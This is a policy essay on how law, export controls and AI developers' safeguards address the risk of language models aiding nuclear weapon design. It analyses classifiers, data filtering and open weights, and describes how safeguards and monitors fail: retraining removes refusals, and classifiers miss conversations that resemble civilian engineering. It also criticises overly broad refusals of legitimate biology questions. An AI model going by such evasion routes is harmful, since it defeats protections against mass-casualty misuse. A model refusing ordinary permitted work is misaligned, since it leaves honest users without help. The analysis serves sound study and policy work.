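According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, existing export controls can cover a model as software or as technology. But the software must usually be "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and the technology must be "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained specifically to design centrifuges might meet these tests, but a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly would not. Software and information in the public domain are also generally exempt, so if Wassenaar members added models to the control list, they would have to narrow this exemption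 too. Otherwise, a developer could escape the controls by publishing a model's weights.

Catch-all controls already cover unlisted software and technology that are going to a nuclear weapons programme. They work when the exporter knows the customer, or when the government warns the exporter about one. Someone who publishes a model's weights online doesn't know who downloads them. Pan and Cheng note that once a model runs on local hardware, nobody can verify its end use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls help only at the right chokepoints. The weights can be controlled only before the developer first publishes them.

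Wassenaar is also an awkward forum because it needs consensus among members that include Russia but not China, whose companies make many of the most capable open models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also needs consensus, but it includes China and already deals with nuclear technology, so it might be a better place to agree a narrow rule on models built for sensitive nuclear work. Governments may act alone first. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

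### What American states can require

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden part of it. Under a doctrine called field pre-emption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for the federal government. They say nuclear information may be such a subject because the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers.

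They probably overstate the risk. A 1959 amendment to the Act preserves some state authority for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law against a plutonium company. SB 1047's liability for actual disasters resembles the liability in that case. A state that tried to decide which nuclear facts are secret would have a much weaker case.

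California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on transparency. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, if that help contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not require a specific test of a model's nuclear abilities or set a level of ability at which a company must hold back a model. Companies can also black out details in what they publish to protect national security.

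SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in "substantially similar form". It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover a new combination of public facts, so the compilation problem remains open. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

Congress could override all of these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation, but Congress removed it from the final bill. Republicans tried again that November with a defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt burdensome state AI laws, but its proposal had not become law by June, according to CPO Magazine.

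### The European code of practice

The European Union addresses nuclear risk more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice completed in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk for these models, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the code treats as one kind. It covers the risk that a model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to design, acquire or use such weapons. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluate the model against it, add safeguards where needed, and report to the EU's AI Office.

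Open-weight models are not exempt. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that because such models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users. This is sensible, although users can remove many of those safeguards.

The code is better suited to biology than to nuclear weapons. It calls for evidence that companies may be unable to collect without access to secrets. The EU has no weapons laboratory, and France is its only member with nuclear weapons, so the AI Office would need French or American help to check a company's nuclear assessment properly.

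### The federal position in late 2026

American federal policy on AI now relies mostly on voluntary testing, which concentrates on dangers other than nuclear weapons. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models, and a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says those tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NNSA's testing of Claude is a separate arrangement.

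The government's voluntary review also apparently leaves out open-weight models, which Zhang and Henderson consider most urgent. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for including them. People often object that testing is pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that users can get around those of closed models too, and that the government could still put pressure on the websites and cloud companies that host a dangerous model. For nuclear secrets, a better answer is that a model could be tested before release with its safeguards already removed, so the government would know whether to object while it still could.

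Export policy has moved back towards controlling hardware. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not those of open ones. The government never enforced it. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and added restrictions on chips and on overseas data centres that serve companies from countries of concern.

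Recent official documents on AI and secret information give no guidance to a private developer whose model may have derived a secret. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), amended in January 2026, governs the department's own use of the technology. A notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the government's classification system, sets out how agencies should use AI with classified information.

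Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing the government's approach to advanced models as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The article says officials have no specific authority to block a model's release. Nuclear secrets may be an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act lets the government go to court to stop a disclosure before it happens. The government has not publicly used that power against an AI developer, and Zhang and Henderson wonder whether it would help for long. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government may do better to concentrate on the later steps towards a weapon than on the information.

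## What can AI developers do, and how well does it work?

AI developers have five main ways to keep a model from helping a weapon builder. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with a classifier, remove dangerous material from its training data, reserve its riskier abilities for vetted users, and keep its weights private. These safeguards probably stop most casual misuse of closed models. They offer much less protection against a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones.

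### Training a model to refuse

After a model's initial training on a huge collection of text, developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer. This safeguard applies to every conversation from the day of release, and nobody has to read what users write. The training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Determined users can still get past refusals, and *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the AI research group EleutherAI, treats this as a sign that such safeguards are fragile.

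A question about plutonium chemistry could come from a student, a journalist, an engineer at a reprocessing plant or a weapons programme, and a model cannot tell which. Answering every such question would sometimes help a weapons programme, but most of the people affected by a blanket refusal would be honest users. Developers therefore have a reason to keep refusals narrow and to look for suspicious conversations separately.

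### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. Anthropic built it from the NNSA's list of risk indicators, which distinguish conversations that might concern weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

The classifier was awkward to test because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the classifier.

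Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96.2 percent accurate overall. It caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so its only errors were concerning prompts it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the tool had mistaken harmless conversations for harmful ones, but was later corrected.

We can also estimate the share of concerning prompts in the test from these three percentages. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign. A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance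 of achieving it.

The 96 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use, where almost every conversation is harmless. If only 10 conversations in a million were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it measured the final figures on new prompts or on ones its staff had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the real error rates are probably higher.

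### How many flags would be real?

Suppose 10 in a million conversations are concerning, and the classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. All three rates are assumptions, though the 95 percent is close to Anthropic's test result.

| | Concerning | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |

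Only about one flag in a thousand is real. The classifier correctly clears 99 percent of harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. Catching every concerning conversation would barely help, adding an average of only one real flag per two million conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would help far more, leaving about 100 false flags per million conversations and making roughly one flag in 12 real.

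Human reviewers would need more than 800 hours to check 10,010 flags at five minutes each, and they would find nine or ten real cases. People who see a thousand false alarms for each real one also tend to stop looking carefully. With so many false alarms, a company could not sensibly close accounts or call the police because of a single flag.

Anthropic uses a further automated check called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. If such a check kept 95 percent of the real flags and 1 percent of the false ones, reviewers would have about 109 cases per million conversations, or nine hours' work. These rates are also assumptions, and they may be optimistic, because the second AI system may well misjudge the same conversations as the first. But the extra context seems to help. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier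 flagged some conversations that were only about those events, and the summaries correctly identified them as harmless.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent across all conversations may be too pessimistic, since a good classifier should almost never flag a recipe or a tax question. But then most of the false alarms would fall on people who work with nuclear subjects. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million are about nuclear matters, including the 10 concerning ones, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless 990 and no other conversations. It then produces about 50 false flags, and roughly one flag in six is real. That is a good result for the company's reviewers, but a nuclear engineering student who has 100 harmless conversations about nuclear matters in a year can expect five false flags.

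If the company only reviews flagged conversations, the student may never notice, though a stranger might read the coursework. If the classifier blocks the answer, the student loses a useful tool and may switch to a less careful company's model. Biologists already have this problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and which hands some requests in risky fields to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. Users of Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

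The missed cases are harder to judge. A classifier's misses are probably not random, because the conversations it misses are likely to be those that most resemble civilian engineering. Someone building a weapon would need help many times, but a classifier that misses 5 percent of concerning conversations could still miss all of that person's if they all resemble civilian engineering. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time is also less effective against the compilation problem, in which no single exchange looks alarming.

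### What has happened since the launch

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic. The company did not say how much. If it were one conversation in five, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the concerning conversations it monitors would catch only 19 percent of all concerning conversations.

Anthropic's main example of the classifier succeeding in real use involved its own employees, who did not know about the classifier. They were testing Claude with deliberately dangerous prompts, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This shows that it works on conversations its builders did not write. But professional testers may write more obviously dangerous prompts than a cautious engineer would, and there is no public report of the classifier catching anyone who was trying to build a weapon. Such people are presumably very rare,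 so the lack of a reported case is little evidence for or against the classifier.

In an October WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the classifier would work, and Khlaaf objected that it was pointless if Claude had never seen nuclear secrets. Even if Claude hasn't seen them and its answers are useless, the classifier could still help by revealing that someone is trying to build a weapon, provided that someone follows up on the alert.

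Following up on what monitoring finds takes people who know the subject. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts in July 2026 to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. In September the company said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (PBS News, 2026). This is good evidence that monitoring can find real misuse, but it is not evidence about nuclear weapons.

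A classifier can also fail because it is not switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over 11 months. The company had been testing and improving these classifiers for longer than the nuclear one, and considered biology a more urgent risk. There is no public information on whether the nuclear classifier now covers all of Claude's traffic, or on any newer error rates. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the June 2026 release, lists classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI. The nuclear classifier isn't on the list, but it may run separately as a monitor that does not block answers.

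### The Frontier Model Forum and other developers

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. By December 2026, none seems to have publicly reported doing so. Some may use it without announcing it, since companies don't always describe their monitoring.

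The Forum's workstream on nuclear risks also tries to get its members and outside experts to agree on the main threats. In 2025 the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains that participants focused on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities, partly because private companies can study these without access to weapon secrets.

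The update mentions classifiers and removing training data only as possible safeguards. It describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should provide them. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do, because access to material is the main obstacle for a malicious group.

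That seems right for terrorists but is less helpful for a state that can produce its own material. The Forum's plan to develop tests that use no classified information has the same limitation, because these tests can cover site security much better than weapon design.

Wider adoption of the classifier would also leave some models unmonitored. The NNSA may be unwilling to give its indicators to a Chinese company, and the company may not want to base its monitoring on a list from an American weapons agency. A developer that only publishes its models' weights has no conversations to monitor.

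### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusals and classifiers are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous information it has learned. Developers can also try to keep the model from learning that information by deleting documents from the training data. The best public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind EleutherAI's blog post. The researchers used biology as their test case and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

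The researchers had another AI model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their strictest filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict version, used in the final phase, sent the suspicious documents to a classifier that could restore harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

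O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. On the version of the test that did not let a model compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant biology text. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the dataset and test questions they used. A government could easily afford that, but it would also need experts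 to choose or write the material, and a government with enough of those experts would need the model less.

Filtering did not stop models from answering well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A model with web search can find such passages itself, and a user can supply them from a library. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using supplied passages in some tests. But no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

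O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a document by searching, its user usually could too, so the model adds little. This is only partly reassuring, because much of AI's value to a weapon builder would come from explaining and combining documents rather than finding them. Filtering would be most useful for facts that are rare, precise and hard to find, which are also the facts a user is least able to supply.

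The researchers also trained the models on documents containing false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to recover. This barely helped, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models guess the right answers.

Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time, with more modest results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A classifier scored each training document, and the researchers removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

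Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Most tests of harmless abilities showed no clear loss, although the mathematics results were noisy. The unfiltered model scored so little above guessing that the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a leading model.

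Chen and colleagues used artificial examples to test six ways of spotting harmful documents, and prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked best. But when they added that method to their filter as a further check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. This failure matters for the nuclear classifier too, because Anthropic's published accuracy figures for it come entirely from artificial examples.

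Neither study shows that filtering would work for nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. Chen and colleagues' filter covered nuclear content, but they measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark with questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also used chemistry and biology to check for damage to neighbouring subjects, so the experiment did not show whether a nuclear filter would make a model worse at reactor physics.

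Filtering might be easier for nuclear weapons in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues think it works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and weapon engineering fits that description better than nuclear physics does. A developer could delete the engineering details and keep the physics textbooks. It would be harder to keep material on history, arms control and nuclear energy, because it shares so many words with the engineering details. A capable model might also infer some of the deleted facts from the remaining text, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

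More precise filters may reduce the accidental damage. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn the unwanted subject by about 7,000, while the model kept its abilities in related fields.

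Some developers already filter their data, but outsiders can't judge how well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, and hazardous biological knowledge in particular, from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. They have commercial and copyright reasons for secrecy, and a detailed list of deleted nuclear documents would also show weapon builders what to read.

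### Access for vetted users

A safeguard that blocks dangerous work also blocks some legitimate research. Developers can reduce this problem by giving people they trust a less restricted model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and initially offered it only to selected partners.

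The same arrangement could help nuclear engineers. A company could relax the classifier for a customer after checking that they work for a licensed reactor operator or a national laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version that suits models trained on filtered data. The general model would lack the sensitive knowledge, and the developer would connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Removing someone's access to a database is much easier than removing knowledge from a model.

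Students would be harder to accommodate. They usually have no security clearance or employer to vouch for them, and AI companies are no better than governments at predicting what a foreign student will do ten years later. Universities could vouch for a whole course, but that would mainly help students at well-known institutions.

Vetting also depends on people staying trustworthy, and someone like A.Q. Khan would probably have passed an AI company's check. So a developer should still monitor vetted accounts, perhaps more closely than ordinary ones, since their users can do more with the model. Reviewers would know what work to expect from each customer, which should make unusual requests easier to spot.

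### Keeping the weights private

All of these measures work better when the developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers. It can then fix a weakness for every user at once, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of this or vet users, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, a protection they had added after the main training quickly stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. Data filtering is therefore the only technical safeguard here that stays with the weights when people copy them, though it cannot stop users from supplying the missing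 documents.

Licence terms are a weak substitute for technical control, because a government secretly violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unlikely to comply with a software licence. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

Withholding weights also protects the public only until someone else releases a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's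 was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

Other measurements show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the private results could be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

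None of these sources measured nuclear knowledge, so the lag in that area could be shorter or longer. But even ten months is short compared with a weapons programme. South Africa's took five years, the fastest of the successful programmes in Hymans's study that began after 1970. A government starting today could begin with a closed model, or an open one a few months behind, and switch to better open models as they appeared.

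The delay is more useful to those trying to stop such a programme. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous new ability, its developer and the government have perhaps three to ten months to study it before a similar ability appears in a model that anyone can download. They could use that time to warn inspectors or persuade other developers to filter their data. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing weights in stages, with each step depending on evidence of safety. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the least cautious capable developer largely determines how long the delay lasts.

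## Should nuclear research be published differently now that AI can read it?

AI developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so some researchers would rather control what models can learn from. For nuclear science, that would mean changing how scientists publish. This would do little to restrict the existing literature, which libraries, companies and private users have already copied many times. It might do more to restrict a small amount of new material, mainly detailed engineering data and specialised software that few people have seen.

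Hardly anyone seems to have worked out a proposal for changing how nuclear papers are published. Biologists have gone much further, and two of their schemes are detailed enough to try on nuclear research. One is for deciding whether to publish a risky result, and the other is for limiting access to data that could train dangerous AI models.

### Leaving the rules alone

Under current American rules, researchers and journals decide what to publish, and the main legal limit is on Restricted Data. Changing these rules would add little protection against the misuse of old papers, since no new rule can retrieve them. The current rules' main weakness is the compilation problem, in which papers that are harmless individually can be dangerous when combined.

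Whether that weakness justifies a change depends on how much of the unpublished information a weapon builder needs is likely to appear in journals. For a crude fission weapon, the amount is probably small. The Nth Country team found enough published information to design one in the 1960s, and later programmes mostly had other problems. New publications could matter more for advanced enrichment methods, but the United States can already restrict such work, as it did with the SILEX laser process.

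### Reviewing papers before publication

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a review process that the research organisation RAND designed for its own work on biological risks. The process covers information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. Researchers complete a short form when they propose a project and a longer one within eight weeks of starting, then repeat both before they publish. The short form takes less than half an hour and the longer one about an hour.

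The researchers describe who might misuse their results and what good the results could do. They also score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. A grid converts the two scores into a recommendation: publish everything, leave out hazardous details such as methods or datasets, share the results only with selected people, or don't do the research. With a likelihood of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for example, the recommendation is to publish without the hazardous details. RAND's managers make the final decision. In difficult cases they can consult a board that includes outside experts, but they don't have to follow its advice.

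This grid would work badly for nuclear papers because it groups very different small probabilities together. Its lowest likelihood score covers both "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", which means anything up to 20 percent on the American intelligence scale the grid is based on. Almost every nuclear paper would probably get that score, since no single paper is likely to lead to a bomb. If a nuclear explosion in a city would kill 100,000 people, a paper that raised the chance of one by a percentage point would cause 1,000 deaths on average, and a paper that raised it by a hundredth of a point would cause 10. The grid would put both papers in the same square.

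Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest calculating the expected harm directly when an event is unlikely but grave. For nuclear research, the calculation would be mostly guesswork, because nobody can estimate even to within a factor of 100 how much one paper on reactor physics changes the risk of an attack.

A narrower test would be more practical. Reviewers could ask whether a draft contains an engineering detail that solves a known difficulty in enrichment, reprocessing or weaponization, whether that detail is already public, and whether civilian readers need it. But reviewers would have to know what weapon builders find difficult, and much of that is secret. A national laboratory could apply the test to its own staff's drafts, but a university committee generally could not, and would either approve nearly everything or send anything that looked alarming to the government.

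Review by journals would also work less well than it did in 1940, when Gregory Breit's committee persuaded editors to hold back papers on fission. Many authors now post papers online before any journal has seen them, so the review would have to happen at the laboratory or the funding agency. Such reviews have a poor record in biology. Atanda and colleagues report that earlier American policies on risky biological research caught only a small fraction of the relevant work, and that slow, opaque procedures discouraged people from using the system.

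### Graded access to data and code

A scientist can publish a paper's conclusions and still limit who gets the underlying data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for biology. The system would sort new data on viruses and other pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
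|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with an approved project |
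| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Users who have also passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave it. If they trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay there too. Health researchers in England already study patient records through OpenSAFELY, a system of this kind.

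There is some evidence that such controls would affect what models can do. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain virus data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting other such sequences. Anyone who obtained the missing data could therefore restore some of the ability, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data itself rather than rely on each developer to leave it out.

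Under their plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Researchers would classify their own projects before collecting data, and committees would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants.

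RAND, by contrast, leaves the decision to the organisation that did the research. Bloomfield and colleagues think this is probably inappropriate for data that could train dangerous models, because institutions and funders may be too lenient about research they support. In nuclear science they could easily be too strict instead, because an official may face an inquiry for approving a harmful release but is seldom questioned for blocking a useful one. An independent appeal would therefore be at least as important for nuclear researchers as for biologists.

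A nuclear version of the scheme could cover new simulation programs, the measurements that engineers use to check them, and detailed manufacturing data. Some programs are already restricted, and at Oak Ridge the leading AI models could not write working input files for them. Graded access would do much less for programs and data already in wide circulation. Some of the biological safeguards would also need changing. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting decoy records to catch intruders, but a false record in a reactor safety database could mislead an engineer. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, and regulators would need a similar exception for safety data after a reactor accident.

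### Keeping open papers out of training data

Scientists could leave a paper open to human readers but try to keep AI developers from training on it. Today developers make this choice, because they select the training data. Publishers could also put papers behind a login, which would keep out web crawlers that respect it, or forbid AI training in their licences. These measures would best suit papers with rare, precise engineering details, since the filtering experiments in biology suggest that models have the most trouble recovering that kind of knowledge.

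Licences that forbid AI training might keep some obscure facts out of cooperative developers' future models, but a developer that ignores licences would use the papers anyway. To also stop models from reading the papers through web search, publishers would have to block AI tools entirely, which would affect students who want help with a difficult passage.

Some civilian researchers, including Almeldein and colleagues, want developers to add nuclear training data rather than filter it out. A good filter could remove weapon engineering and keep reactor safety, but the two overlap in areas such as the chemistry of used fuel. Someone would have to decide whether to remove material that is relevant to both.

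### Withdrawing old documents

In the United States, an agency can take its own documents off its website, and the Department of Energy can rule that a document contains Restricted Data. The sensible test would be whether the document reveals something still sensitive and hard to find elsewhere. Withdrawal works when there are few copies and officials know who has them, as with the Scientific American article in 1950. It can't work as well for a document that has been online for years. Deleting the document also doesn't affect any open-weight model already trained on it.

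Withdrawing a document can also reveal that it matters, as happened with the sentence cut from the Smyth Report. Computers can now compare whole archives to find what has been removed. Officials should still act quickly after a recent mistake, such as the posting of the Iraqi nuclear papers, because people make more copies every day. For a document that has been public for decades, withdrawal would probably attract more readers than it stopped.

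### Where the comparison with biology fails

In both fields, most research is useful and harmless, a small part could help someone cause mass deaths, and rules in one country do little if scientists elsewhere publish the same thing. But a nuclear weapon needs controlled material that its builder can't grow.

According to Atanda and colleagues, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. Working from open literature, the group set up a basic laboratory and began to grow bacteria, but it never carried out the planned attack. The literature took al-Qaeda only part of the way to a biological weapon. A group that had read as much about nuclear weapons would still have had no fissile material to work with.

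Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and what they order, which is the closest thing biology has to a control on fissile material. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in this screening and in safeguards on AI models. Screening is a weaker barrier than fissile material controls because a microbe, unlike uranium, multiplies once someone has it, so biologists have more reason than nuclear scientists to restrict information.

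Bloomfield and colleagues would control only newly created data, which makes sense in a field where laboratories keep producing large, expensive datasets that nobody has copied yet. But much of the knowledge relevant to a first nuclear weapon dates from the 1940s to the 1960s, so a rule limited to new data would miss nearly all of it. Extending the rule to old data would make it almost impossible to enforce.

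The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 also used specialised models, which learn from genetic sequences and proteins. A language model learns mostly from prose, and the same fact may appear in a textbook, a conference paper and a court case. Even within biology, Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise their levels if models could learn dangerous skills from less sensitive data, and they note that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with nuclear data, so the case for removing that data rests on an analogy with biology.

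### What restriction would cost

Reactor operators, regulators and universities use published research on how fuel, metals and cooling systems behave. If part of it moved to a restricted database, fewer people would be able to find its mistakes. A carelessly written rule would also harm medicine, because the chemistry that separates medical isotopes from irradiated material overlaps with reprocessing. Nuclear engineering students need much of the same research, and a country that trains fewer of them will eventually have fewer people to run and inspect its reactors.

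There are no good figures for these losses. Experience with human genetic data suggests that delays could account for much of the loss. Bloomfield and colleagues report that scientists who want such data from the US National Institutes of Health have to apply to committees, which can take months to decide. Some applicants thought the decisions were arbitrary, and appealing was difficult or impossible. A company with a compliance department could cope with this more easily than a small university laboratory.

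Restrictions could also conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for that purpose. This right was on the agenda of the treaty's 2026 review conference (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). It covers only activities that comply with the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons, so a narrow limit on weapon-related data would probably be compatible with it. A broad limit on reactor research would be much harder to defend.

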